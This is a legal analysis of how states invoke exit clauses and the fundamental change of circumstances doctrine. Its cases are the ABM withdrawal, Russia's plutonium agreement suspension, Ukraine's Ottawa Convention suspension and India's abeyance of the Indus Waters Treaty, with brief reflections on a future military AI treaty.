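Others also failed to separate the exit clause from the plea of fundamental change of circumstances. Christol described the notice as relying on such a change, although he accepted that the United States had a legal right to give it. Kulaga reports that some commentators see the notice as both a use of the exit clause and a separate plea of fundamental change. He finds it more convincing to treat it only as a use of the exit clause, because the note followed the clause's language and its six-month period.

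### What an exit clause adds to Article 62

The "supreme interests" formula also appears in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice instead of six. The formula requires much less of a state than Article 62 does.

| | Exit clause in the ABM Treaty | Article 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state that wants to leave | The state makes a claim, which the other parties may dispute |
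| What must have happened | Extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject | A fundamental change in circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty |
| Must the change be unforeseen? | No | Yes |
| Must it radically transform the obligations? | No | Yes |
| Notice | Six months, with a statement of the events | Normally at least three months under the Vienna Convention, and consultation under custom |
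| Result | Withdrawal from the treaty | Termination, withdrawal or suspension |

In replies to Kirgis in 2001, several lawyers argued about whether anyone can review a state's decision to leave. André de Hoogh, of the University of Groningen, raised the case of North Korea, which gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, Britain and the United States questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. The United Nations Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, and it did. De Hoogh asked why the most powerful state in the world should be freer to leave than a small one. He thought a court with jurisdiction could decide whether the events met the terms of the clause.

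David Sloss, an American law professor who had worked on the North Korean case in government, remembered it differently. As far as he could recall, neither the three governments nor the Security Council had challenged North Korea's right to judge its own supreme interests. They had reminded North Korea of its duty to explain itself and applied political pressure. He thought Russia could and should do the same to the United States, but he did not think the question was one for a court.

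Cédric van Assche, a researcher in Brussels, took a position between the two. He argued that a state may judge its own interests, but that a court can determine whether extraordinary events occurred.

The words "it decides" support Sloss on supreme interests. Van Assche's point is also persuasive, because a state that invented an attack or cited an unrelated dispute to leave a missile treaty would not be applying the clause in good faith. This made little difference in 2001. The attacks of 11 September were real, although the attackers used airliners rather than missiles. De Hoogh himself conceded that it would be hard to find a court with jurisdiction, since the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's authority.

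An exit clause does not automatically rule out a plea of changed circumstances, since the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal on either ground. But a state that can decide for itself when to leave has little need to prove the plea's five conditions to others. The legal scholars Lekkas and Tzanakopoulos, whom Kulaga cites, therefore describe any reliance on changed circumstances in 2001 as superfluous.

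The plea might still be useful to a state that wants to avoid the notice period, suspend the treaty for a time, or escape duties that continue after withdrawal, such as those under the Energy Charter Treaty. A tribunal would probably be sceptical, because if the parties agreed that even a threat to a state's supreme interests required six months' notice, it is hard to see why a less specific rule should let the state leave at once. The state could reply that the parties had ordinary emergencies in mind, not the particular change that occurred. This argument is reasonable if the change makes it dangerous to wait out the notice period, but it would need strong evidence.

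A notice period also gives the other side time to respond before the old limits disappear. After the United States announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it had to obey the treaty's limits for another six months while it negotiated with Russia, which disapproved of the withdrawal. On 24 May 2002, about three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed a new treaty to reduce each side's strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Both presidents already wanted reductions, so the notice period did not cause that agreement, but it did give Russia time to respond. Drafters of an AI treaty have to weigh that benefit against how much AI can change in six months.

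Kirgis warned that if Russia accepted the American reasons without protest, other states might cite them as a precedent for leaving arms treaties with similar clauses. As states accept loose explanations more often, less "extraordinary" events become enough to justify withdrawal.

### Russia and the plutonium agreement, 2016

The Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement of 2000 required Russia and the United States each to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium no longer needed for defence. It entered into force in July 2011. President Vladimir Putin suspended it by decree on 3 October 2016.

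The decree gave three reasons: a fundamental change of circumstances, a threat to strategic stability from hostile American actions, and the inability of the United States to carry out its obligations under the agreement. Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister, explained the first two. According to Kulaga's summary of his statements, he cited economic sanctions, the expansion of NATO's military infrastructure, American troops near Russia's border, talk of a containment policy, and threats of terrorist attacks in Russian cities. He said these amounted to a fundamental change under the Vienna Convention. However, the rule applied between the two states only as customary law.

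Putin also sent parliament a bill, which became law that month, with conditions for resuming the agreement. The United States would have to:

- reduce its forces and military infrastructure in countries that had joined NATO after 1 September 2000 to their earlier level;
- repeal the Magnitsky Act, which penalised Russian officials over human rights abuses, and the anti-Russian parts of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine;
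- lift all its sanctions and compensate Russia for the damage, including the cost of Russia's own counter-sanctions;
- present a clear plan for disposing of its plutonium irreversibly.

These conditions look more like an opening position in a negotiation than a description of the circumstances on which the agreement was based. If a real change of circumstances has suspended a treaty, the treaty should resume when the change is reversed. Article 62 does not entitle a state to compensation for sanctions that the state itself imposed.

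The date of the agreement also weakens Russia's argument. The Baltic states and several other countries joined NATO in 2004, seven years before Russia allowed the agreement to enter into force. If a smaller NATO had been an essential basis of its consent, Russia could have refused to let the agreement take effect. The sanctions and troop movements after 2014 are stronger grounds because they came later, but they did not change what Russia had promised to do with its plutonium. Russia's argument resembles Hungary's claim about the end of socialist cooperation, which the International Court of Justice found too remote from the purpose of a dam treaty.

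Russia's complaint about how the United States was carrying out the agreement was more promising. The United States had planned to turn its plutonium into reactor fuel, but after the cost of the plant rose sharply, the Obama administration proposed to dilute the plutonium and bury it. Russia had not agreed to this method and argued that the plutonium would remain recoverable. A state would normally base such a complaint on material breach under Article 60, which does not require a change of circumstances. But Russia would have had to prove that the American plan already violated an essential provision, and in 2016 the United States could still say it was trying to negotiate a new method.

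The American government regretted the suspension and disputed Russia's account of the facts. It argued that continuing the agreement was in both countries' national interest. Kulaga takes this argument as a sign that the United States was willing to debate the plea in terms of security interests. The argument may equally have been a diplomatic appeal, since officials at press briefings rarely go through the five conditions of Article 62.

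Russia stated in 2016 that it would not use the plutonium covered by the agreement for weapons or other military purposes. This helped keep open the possibility of resuming the agreement, as the law on suspension requires. The United States did not meet Russia's conditions, and the suspension lasted nine years. In October 2025 both houses of the Russian parliament approved a law denouncing the agreement, and Putin signed it on the 27th. According to a note accompanying the bill, the United States had taken further hostile steps that fundamentally changed the strategic balance. Russia had long since stopped carrying out the agreement, so the denunciation mainly removed the prospect of resuming it.

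### Are vital interests coming back?

Kulaga argues more broadly that governments are returning to the older doctrine of vital interests, which the International Court of Justice called the "traditional view" in 1973. Besides Russia, he cites a Danish law of May 2017 that allowed the government to stop following European asylum procedures during a large influx of refugees. The minister justified the law by claiming that a state may abandon a treaty if unforeseen changes make carrying it out a serious threat to the state's existence or welfare. Kulaga also cites Geoffrey Cox, who said in 2019 that a state may withdraw from a treaty "no longer compatible with its fundamental interests".

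He also describes a related habit of treating a new national constitution as a fundamental change. Ecuador's Constitutional Court used that reasoning against an investment treaty with Chile in 2010, but when the president ended the treaty in 2017, he relied on its withdrawal clause, much as Bush had done.

Kulaga does not welcome the trend, because a government that can decide for itself that its vital interests are at stake has in effect also decided that the change was fundamental and that the old circumstances were essential. The other conditions of Article 62 then no longer restrain it. But vital interests could also be used to narrow the rule. At the Vienna conference, the Byelorussian delegation suggested limiting the plea to cases where a state could not perform the treaty at all or where the treaty conflicted with its "most vital interests". Kulaga admits that recent practice does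 not clearly show which use governments intend.

The Danish law supports him best, because the minister stated the old doctrine almost word for word. The three security exits fit it less well. In 1941 Biddle relied on the theory of an implied condition. He argued that the peacetime conditions behind the convention had disappeared, so he did not need to claim that American survival depended on loading ships beyond its limits.

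Lavrov's statements about Russia's suspension are better evidence that governments use the plea to retaliate against an unfriendly partner than that they use it to protect themselves. The suspension sounds more like the old doctrine, and Kulaga reads it as an appeal to self-preservation, but that doctrine was about treaties whose *performance* endangered the state. Lavrov complained about sanctions and troops, which Russia would have faced whether or not it kept disposing of plutonium.

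The ABM Treaty is the case where compliance plausibly did endanger a state, at least if one accepts Bush's view of the missile threat. Kulaga concedes that the United States did not invoke Article 62 when it withdrew, but he thinks the treaty's exit clause shows that states still want a right to leave when their vital interests are at risk. He is right, but the clause is also evidence against reviving the doctrine of fundamental change, because governments would have less reason to negotiate such clauses if they believed general international law already gave them the same right.

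Yoo and Delahunty stated the old idea more directly in their memo, writing that a US president must be able to suspend a treaty obligation if a radical change in circumstances would make performance "a grave threat to the national security". They cited Alexander Hamilton, who in 1793 urged George Washington to consider suspending the alliance with France after its revolution. Hamilton argued that a treaty "pernicious to the State is of itself void".

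However, they were writing about the president's power under the American constitution, and they accepted that using it might breach international law and expose the United States to sanctions. The government partly rescinded the memo in 2009, according to the Knight Institute's archive entry, *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*. Washington had not followed Hamilton's advice either, and the French treaties stayed in force until Congress ended them in 1798.

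## Ukraine and the landmine ban, 2025

In 2025 Ukraine wanted to escape the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, which bans mines designed to explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Ukraine was fighting Russia, which had never joined the convention and was laying these mines on a large scale. Bush could leave the ABM Treaty by using its exit clause, but the Ottawa Convention's exit clause has no effect during a war, so Ukraine turned to Article 62.

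### An exit that closes in wartime

Each party to the mine ban undertakes in Article 1 "never under any circumstances" to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Article 19 forbids reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty when it joins.

Article 20 allows any party to withdraw. The state must notify the other parties, the United Nations Security Council and the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary (its official record-keeper), and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal normally takes effect after six months. But if the state is in an armed conflict on that date, it remains bound until the conflict ends.

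The negotiators had considered a looser rule. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) reports that Austria's first draft let a state leave on 90 days' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", much like the withdrawal clause in the ABM Treaty. Some governments wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because a state might use it during a war, when the ban mattered most. Mexico suggested the wartime delay, which already existed in a 1977 protocol on the laws of war.

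One government also proposed that a state could use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". Maslen and Herby, who both attended the conference for the Red Cross, write that the others "roundly rejected" this. According to *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), the United States wanted a right to withdraw if attacked, among other things, and left the talks when it saw that it would lose a vote. Delegates told Velin that China and Russia would not sign an unambiguous ban in the foreseeable future. The governments that adopted the text therefore knew that some very large armies would probably keep their mines.

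### The ground Ukraine gave

Ukraine ratified the treaty in 2005. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawing from it, but the government then chose to suspend it instead. Parliament passed the necessary law on 15 July, with 299 of the 334 members present voting in favour, according to the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025). The law took effect on 17 July, and Ukraine notified the UN the next day.

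In its one-sentence notification, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), Ukraine states that it has decided to suspend the treaty "as of July 17, 2025", in accordance with "the provisions of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties". The notification contains no reasons and no reference to a specific article of the Convention.

The law that parliament passed is more specific, describing the suspension as "guided by the provisions of Article 62", according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). In his analysis for the Lieber Institute, Kolb was puzzled that the depositary had not addressed the changed-circumstances argument. A likely explanation is that Ukraine left it out of the notification.

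### Ukraine's argument

Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that Russia had used antipersonnel mines since 2014, and on a mass scale since 2022, which gave it "an asymmetric advantage". Ukrinform's *MFA explains Ukraine's decision to withdraw from Ottawa Convention* reports the ministry's view that these circumstances did not exist when Ukraine signed and ratified the treaty, and that nobody could have foreseen them. The ministry added that the imbalance restricted Ukraine's right to defend itself under the UN Charter, and that Ukraine's survival as a state was at stake.

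In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. According to Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), the bill's drafters argued that Russia's invasion destroyed an essential basis of Ukraine's consent to the mine ban, because Ukraine had relied on that promise when it joined.

The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks* sets out the case most fully. Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, lawyers at the Ukrainian defence ministry, wrote it in a personal capacity. They concede that an ordinary war would not be enough, because governments wrote the treaty to apply in war. They see the failure of the security guarantees and an alleged Russian intention to destroy the Ukrainian nation as much more serious changes.

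They also write that Ukraine missed the treaty's deadline for destroying its mines, but cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million to 3.4 million between 2015 and 2020, when Russian-backed forces were already fighting in the east. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the other parties to address the problem of a member being attacked by a non-member, but Zavorotko and Plotnikov write that nobody responded. By 2025 mines and other explosives had contaminated around 23 per cent of the country.

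According to the note accompanying the bill, Ukraine chose suspension because it shared the treaty's principles and intended to comply again once the military threat had passed. Ukraine is a more sympathetic claimant than Russia was in 1870 because it had not caused the change it complained of and sought only temporary relief from a rule that its enemy had never accepted.

### The other parties object

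Switzerland, Austria and Belgium formally objected on 17 October 2025, and Norway and Colombia followed. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025), Switzerland argued that the treaty has no provision for suspension and that even a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. It condemned Russia's war and Russia's mines, but considered Ukraine's announcement to have "no legal effect".

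The parties to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention held their annual meeting in Geneva in the first week of December. Ukraine did not attend. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted the parties to declare suspension "not permitted". In its *ICBL Statement on Universalization* (2025), the coalition warned that merely calling the treaty silent on suspension would not settle the matter. The meeting's *Final report* (2025) affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine, "as a State Party", to stay engaged.

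Zavorotko and Plotnikov had argued in October that such a meeting cannot rule on violations, and that its opinion would carry little authority in Ukraine after it had failed for ten years to deal with Russia's aggression. They are right that the meeting is not a court, but a court interpreting the mine ban would probably give weight to what the parties jointly said it meant. However, the meeting's conclusion does not mention Article 62. Ukraine based its plea on the general law of treaties, so the absence of a right to suspend in the mine ban itself is only part of the answer.

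Five other states left the treaty without legal difficulty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. They also cited the threat from Russia, but they did not have to prove a fundamental change. Because they were at peace, their withdrawals took effect six months later, the last in February 2026. At their meeting, the parties noted the withdrawals "with regret" and accepted that the five were exercising their sovereignty under Article 20.

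Countries that feared a Russian attack could regain the right to use mines, but Ukraine could not because it was already at war, which is a harsh result. The negotiators restricted withdrawal during war because a ban that a state can drop when fighting starts would protect very few civilians. Ukrainians understandably found the distinction hard to accept.

### Kolb's analysis

Kolb begins with the mine ban treaty itself. If a state may withdraw, it can arguably take the milder step of suspending the treaty, provided it meets the conditions for withdrawal. On this reading, Ukraine's suspension is not void but would take effect only after the war.

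He then rules out every general ground in the Vienna Convention except a fundamental change of circumstances. The other parties had not consented, and no later treaty had replaced the ban. Russia could not breach a treaty it had never joined, and even if it had been a party, Article 60 would probably have prevented Ukraine from suspending rules that protect people in a humanitarian treaty. Complying put Ukraine at a disadvantage but was not impossible.

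Kolb considers the plea arguable. Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would not be at a disadvantage in a war against a non-party willing to use mines. Ukraine could also argue that the states had not actually foreseen Russia's aggression and the resulting imbalance.

The first argument is the weaker. The drafters of Article 62 rejected implied conditions as a fiction and required a circumstance essential to the consent of "the parties". Ukraine may well have relied on the Budapest Memorandum, but there is no sign that the other 160 or so states did. Kolb also asks whether the war radically transformed Ukraine's obligations, but does not answer. The duty not to lay mines was the same in 2025 as in 2005, though keeping it had become far more dangerous. Iceland's plea failed in 1973 because it did not meet this condition of radical transformation.

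The treaty's words "never under any circumstances" are a further obstacle to invoking the doctrine. War was traditionally one of the main grounds for invoking it, and the Load Line Convention plausibly assumed peace. But states write treaties on the conduct of war to apply in wartime. Kolb regards the mine ban as primarily a disarmament treaty, though its ban on *using* mines is also part of the law of war, so perhaps an armed conflict cannot justify suspending that part.

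The phrase in Article 1 covers production and stockpiling as well as use, which weighs against dividing the treaty so that Ukraine could make and store mines but not lay them. Such a division would also be little help to Ukraine's army.

In *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*, another article for the Lieber Institute, the American law professor Duncan Hollis is less receptive than Kolb. He points out that the negotiators foresaw that war would tempt states to leave and wrote a clause to stop them. Ukraine can answer that they did not foresee a war like this one. Describing the change this narrowly might have helped Hungary in 1997, but it helps Ukraine less because the ban applies in any circumstances, including those nobody imagined.

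Hollis also rejects the argument from self-defence, because a state's right to defend itself does not release it from the rules on how it fights. He does not think Ukraine could plead necessity either, since the treaty's wording appears to exclude it.

Human Rights Watch argues that Ukraine cannot use Article 62, the Vienna Convention's rule on changed circumstances. Under Article 73, the Convention does not prejudge questions about a treaty that arise from the outbreak of hostilities between states, and Human Rights Watch quotes a leading commentary that treats this as an exception to Article 62. Kolb does not discuss this argument. If it is correct, Ukraine relied on the wrong body of law, because it cited only the Vienna Convention. But Article 73 leaves the question to other rules and does not itself forbid a suspension. Ukraine could still try customary law, although Hollis reads the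 International Law Commission's work on treaties in wartime as unfavourable to suspending humanitarian treaties.

Even a valid plea of fundamental change of circumstances could not have released Ukraine on 17 July, the day before it notified anyone, because both the Vienna Convention and customary international law required it to involve the other parties first. Kolb concludes that Ukraine remains bound during the war, but adds that Article 62 might conceivably apply.

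### When the rival is outside the treaty

Ukraine's complaint about asymmetry rests on both Russia's position outside the treaty and its attack on Ukraine. Russia was already outside the treaty and had mines when Ukraine ratified in 2005. Ukraine knew about that imbalance when it joined, so it cannot count as a change, but Russia's later attack was one.

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines says the national-security exception rejected in 1997 was meant for conflicts with a non-party state or an armed group. If so, the negotiators considered almost exactly Ukraine's situation and refused to make an exception for it. Maslen and Herby describe what seems to be the same proposal without mentioning non-parties, so the campaign's version needs to be checked against the conference papers.

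A government bound by a treaty limiting military AI would probably make a similar argument, saying that a rival outside the treaty had made a breakthrough and that the limits now left it exposed. Like Ukraine, it could not accuse the rival of breaching the treaty, so it would have few grounds left except changed circumstances. It would have one advantage over Ukraine, because the rival's capability might be new, whereas Russia's mines were not. But if the rival was already investing heavily in AI when the treaty was signed, the other parties would answer that everyone knew the rival might pull ahead.

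Much would then depend on why the parties had accepted the limits. The mine ban exists to protect civilians, and Hollis notes that its obligations are not reciprocal, so a party owes them whether or not its enemy has joined. The same would be true of a humanitarian ban on some kind of autonomous weapon. If the parties had instead limited AI to preserve a military balance among themselves, and the text or the negotiating record showed this, an outsider that destroyed the balance might have removed an essential basis of their consent. A state trying to leave would still have to show that its obligations had been transformed. If the treaty's purpose was to restrain an arms race, the other parties could argue that it was written to apply when states felt pressure to keep up with a rival.

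Because Article 20 can stop a state from leaving during a war, it also gives governments that expect one a reason to leave early, as the five did, or never to join, which is Kolb's worry. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

Hollis predicted in July 2025 that other governments would be reluctant to do more than condemn Ukraine, given its predicament. At a meeting in December, they invited Ukraine to a "cooperative dialogue". The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reported at the same meeting that there were increasing indications that Ukraine had used antipersonnel mines in 2024 and 2025, which would mean its use began before it announced the suspension.

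## India and the Indus Waters Treaty, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance". Pakistan could go to a tribunal because the two states were already in arbitration under the treaty, whereas the other parties to the mine ban answered Ukraine at a diplomatic meeting. On 31 August 2026 the arbitrators unanimously rejected India's decision. India had argued, among other things, that circumstances had changed since 1960, and cited better dam technology as one of the changes. The award therefore comes closer to a ruling on technological progress than the Icelandic case did, since the International Court of Justice never had to decide whether modern trawlers could release Iceland from its agreement.

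### Six rivers and no exit clause

India and Pakistan signed the Indus Waters Treaty, brokered by the World Bank, in Karachi on 19 September 1960. The treaty gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin (the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej) and Pakistan most of the water of the three western rivers (the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab). *You Cannot Put a River in Abeyance* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) puts Pakistan's share at roughly 80 per cent of the basin's water.

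The western rivers flow through territory that India administers before they reach Pakistan, so the treaty also limits how India may use them. It allows some irrigation, storage and hydropower. India's new hydropower plants must normally be "run-of-river", meaning they use the river's natural flow and hold back only a little water, known as pondage. The treaty restricts the design of parts such as the spillway and the power intake. Pakistan argued in its request for arbitration that these limits exist to deny India the ability to "control and manipulate" the flow (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA) orders India to honor water-sharing agreement*).

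The Indus Waters Treaty continues until India and Pakistan both agree to end it, and they can change it only by making another treaty. Bar and Bench points out that India's negotiators could have asked for a national-security clause, since the two countries had fought their first war in 1947 and 1948. India signed without one, and the treaty stayed in force through the later wars.

The treaty lets an outside engineer, called a neutral expert, settle certain technical questions. A court of arbitration, made up of lawyers and engineers, can hear any question about the treaty.

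### The letter of 24 April 2025

No dispute escalated in the treaty's first 45 years, but India and Pakistan have argued almost constantly for the past 20 years about Indian hydropower projects on the western rivers, according to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*. India has asked to revisit parts of the treaty since at least 2001, and more systematically since 2023, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *India, the Indus Waters Treaty and the Limits of Good Faith*. In its formal notices, India said that circumstances had fundamentally changed and that the two states needed to reassess their obligations.

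On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. The next day, India announced it would hold the treaty in abeyance "until Pakistan credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism".

A letter from India's water ministry followed on 24 April. Pakistan (2025) reproduced it in its later submissions to the tribunal. India began with its earlier requests to modify the treaty and listed changes in the assumptions behind the sharing of the waters, including "significantly altered population demographics" and the need to develop clean energy faster. It then accused Pakistan of sustained terrorism, which it said had created "security uncertainties" and kept India from making full use of its rights. It also said that Pakistan had broken the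 treaty by refusing to negotiate. The abeyance took effect immediately.

These grounds do not fit the condition India had announced the day before, an end to terrorism. If population growth had removed the basis of the treaty, ending terrorism would not restore it. Russia's plea over the plutonium agreement in 2016 had a similar defect, because Russia's demands had little to do with the circumstances in which the two states had made the agreement. Pakistan argued that India was exploiting the attack to force a renegotiation it already wanted. The letter gives that view some support, though India may well have wanted both a new treaty and an end to the attacks.

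Unlike Russia in 1870, India had asked first. But its notices proposed to modify the treaty, not suspend it, and the letter gave Pakistan no time to respond to a suspension. That is hard to reconcile with the customary duty to consult.

The word "abeyance" was a problem because it is not a term in the law of treaties. Jolly (2025), in *India's Indus Waters Treaty Suspension Has Legitimacy*, took the nearest equivalent to be suspension under Article 62. Pakistan complained that India had never explained what the word meant or its legal basis. This vagueness helps a government, because its treaty partner cannot easily show that the government has failed a legal test it never named. According to Ziegler, the arbitrators later held that India's decision could only be a unilateral suspension or termination.

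### The tribunal that India does not recognise

A five-member Court of Arbitration, set up under the Indus treaty, made the ruling. Many news accounts attribute it to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental organisation in The Hague, but that organisation acted as the secretariat. Sean Murphy, an American professor, chairs the court, and the other members come from Belgium, the United States, Jordan and Australia.

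India's objection to this tribunal predates the Pahalgam attack. Pakistan asked for arbitration on 19 August 2016 over two Indian hydropower plants, Kishenganga and Ratle. On 4 October India asked the World Bank for a neutral expert instead. The Court of Arbitration's *Supplemental Award on the Competence of the Court* (2025) describes India's questions as "essentially identical" to some of Pakistan's. The World Bank paused both appointments that December and lifted the pause in 2022, after which both proceedings went ahead. India argues that the World Bank broke the treaty by allowing the court to be formed.

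The objection has some basis. Two bodies working on the same questions might contradict each other, and under the treaty a neutral expert's decision on matters within his competence binds any court of arbitration. India was also willing to argue before the neutral expert, and did so in 2024. But Pakistan had made its request first, and the treaty lets a court of arbitration decide questions about its own competence. Compulsory arbitration would mean very little if a state could defeat a tribunal by denying that it lawfully existed. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023.

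After the letter of April 2025, the arbitrators asked both states whether the abeyance affected the court's competence. Pakistan replied and India did not. In their award of 27 June 2025, summarised in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders a Supplemental Award on Competence* (2025), the arbitrators held that a state cannot end a case by a decision it takes after the case has begun, so they did not need to decide what "abeyance" meant or whether India could justify it. They applied the same reasoning to the neutral expert's proceedings, even though India had started them.

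Pakistan then asked for a ruling on the treaty's status. In March 2026 it also asked for interim orders about the Ratle plant. The arbitrators held a three-day hearing in April, which India did not attend, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). Like the judges in the case that Iceland boycotted, they had to consider the absent state's arguments. They gathered these from India's letters to Pakistan and the neutral expert, and from its officials' public statements.

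### The five changes

ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the reasoning. It lists five changes that India had cited: demographic shifts, rising energy needs, advances in dam technology, escalating terrorism and climate change. The arbitrators held that none met the strict conditions of the plea, because each was foreseeable in 1960, was not central to the parties' consent, or did not radically alter India's obligations.

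ThePrint gives these reasons together without matching them to particular changes. The table shows where each change looks weakest under the conditions the International Court of Justice applied to Hungary in 1997. The matching is an inference from that judgment and the treaty's terms.

| Change | Condition it probably failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Unforeseen change, and radical transformation of obligations | Governments in 1960 could expect growth, and it does not alter the limits on India's use of the western rivers |
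| Energy needs | The same two | The treaty already provides for Indian hydropower on those rivers |
| Dam technology | The same two | Engineering was bound to improve, and the design limits are the ones India accepted |
| Terrorism | Essential basis of consent | The treaty concerns water, and the two states signed it when they were already hostile |
| Climate change | Radical transformation of obligations | India must let the western rivers flow, apart from its permitted uses, whether they carry more water or less |

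Climate change is the most interesting of these, because very few diplomats in 1960 can have expected it. But the treaty mostly divides the basin by river. India did not promise to deliver a fixed quantity of water down the Chenab each year, so if the Chenab gets drier, Pakistan receives less and India does not have to make up the shortfall. India's argument would have been much stronger if it had guaranteed a minimum volume and melting glaciers had made it impossible to supply that volume without cutting off Indian farmers.

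The argument about dam technology had some merit. In 1997 the International Court of Justice could tell Hungary that its treaty had room for new environmental knowledge, because the two governments could adjust the technical plan. The Indus treaty sets many of its design limits in detailed annexes, which India cannot update without Pakistan's agreement. Limits written for the dams of 1960 can become more expensive to obey as engineers learn to build better ones.

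If new technology let engineers clear silt from a reservoir through large gates low in the dam wall, a plant with such gates might last longer and produce more power, so a rule against them would burden India more than before. The same gates would let India empty the reservoir quickly, and Pakistan wanted the limits to prevent India from controlling the water in this way. The technology would probably also make the limits more valuable to Pakistan. India's obligation would not change, and a tribunal is unlikely to release a state from a limit just because the state has become better at the restricted activity.

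India complained that the treaty stopped it from using technology now available to it, whereas Russia and Iceland had complained that new technology favoured their rivals. India's position is closer to that of an AI-leading state. The award is discouraging for such a state, but it was not a full test of the argument, because India submitted no evidence about what modern dams can do or what it lost because of the limits, and no lawyer argued its case.

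### Foreseen or foreseeable in 1960

ThePrint uses the word "foreseeable". If the arbitrators used it deliberately, they applied the looser test rather than Kolb's, which depends on what the governments actually foresaw. But the word may be a journalist's paraphrase, and it is not enough on its own to show that the arbitrators chose between the two tests.

The choice hardly matters for most of India's list, because negotiators who spent years dividing rivers for irrigation and power must have expected more people, more demand for electricity and better dams. It could matter for climate change, because a few scientists were already studying the effect of carbon dioxide in 1960 but the negotiators probably did not think about it.

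### Sovereignty and material breach

India often described the abeyance as a sovereign decision. The arbitrators replied that no rule lets a state suspend a treaty by invoking its sovereignty. This must be right, because every treaty limits what a sovereign state may do, and the rule that treaties must be kept (*pacta sunt servanda*) would mean nothing if states could rely on their sovereignty to escape them.

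They took the accusations against Pakistan more seriously. Material breach, unlike changed circumstances, requires proof that the other party violated an essential part of the treaty. ThePrint's account covers three alleged breaches.

India said that Pakistan had violated the treaty's "cooperative spirit" by refusing to discuss modifications. The arbitrators found that the treaty does not oblige either state to negotiate amendments. They also found evidence in the correspondence that Pakistan had been willing to discuss adjustments. Pakistan says it offered to talk in the Permanent Indus Commission, the two states' joint body for the rivers, and asked India to specify its concerns.

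India also objected to Pakistan's repeated challenges to Indian hydropower projects. The arbitrators pointed out that the treaty expressly allows such challenges and that India had not accused Pakistan of abusing the procedure, so making them could not be a breach of the treaty.

The arbitrators acknowledged that the accusation of terrorism was serious. But they held that, even assuming it was true, terrorism would not be a material breach of the treaty, because the treaty regulates only the use of the rivers. They also found no evidence that terrorism had stopped India from building on the western rivers, where it has finished many plants and is building others.

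This part of the award leaves a state with little leverage over a partner that will not renegotiate. In 1997 the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate over how to carry out their treaty, but the Indus arbitrators found no duty in the Indus treaty to replace its terms. Pakistan can therefore keep the 1960 terms for as long as it likes, provided it meets its own obligations.

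### Armed conflict and countermeasures

War does not automatically end every treaty between the states that are fighting. Its effect depends on the kind of treaty. An alliance makes no sense between enemies, but an agreement on prisoners of war is written for wartime, and a water treaty still has a purpose then because people downstream need water. India and Pakistan exchanged attacks in May 2025, about two weeks after the abeyance began. The arbitrators concluded that no international armed conflict existed between them at the time of the ruling, and that the treaty would stay in operation during one anyway. It had already done so several times since 1960.

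A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own unlawful conduct. The treaty remains in force, and the state must resume performing it once the other side complies. The other state's unlawful conduct does not have to violate the same treaty. This ground fits India's public position better than changed circumstances, since India had said it would hold the treaty in abeyance until Pakistan ended its support for terrorism.

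Countermeasures also have strict limits. The other state must have broken the law, and the response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube failed the proportionality requirement. The Indus arbitrators found that the abeyance would impair India's human rights obligations, prevent it from resuming performance, and disable the treaty's system for settling disputes. ThePrint does not explain the first two findings. The arbitrators were presumably thinking of how many people live off these rivers and how hard it is to remove a dam once it is built.

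A narrower measure would have been easier for India to defend legally. India could have withheld some cooperation that it could restore within days, and offered evidence linking Pakistan to the attack. Instead, it put the whole treaty in abeyance, including the provisions that would have allowed someone to examine the evidence.

### The academic defence

Several writers defended India's position before the award. Jolly argued in the newspaper Mint that unforeseen and fundamental changes allowed India to suspend the treaty. Bar and Bench more cautiously called Article 62 the only available ground, and a limited one. The article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, added necessity as a ground and relied heavily on India's earlier requests for changes. Pakistan had reportedly left these unanswered, so the article presented the abeyance as the culmination of a long process. It argued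 that states may turn to general international law when a treaty gives them no way to adjust it.

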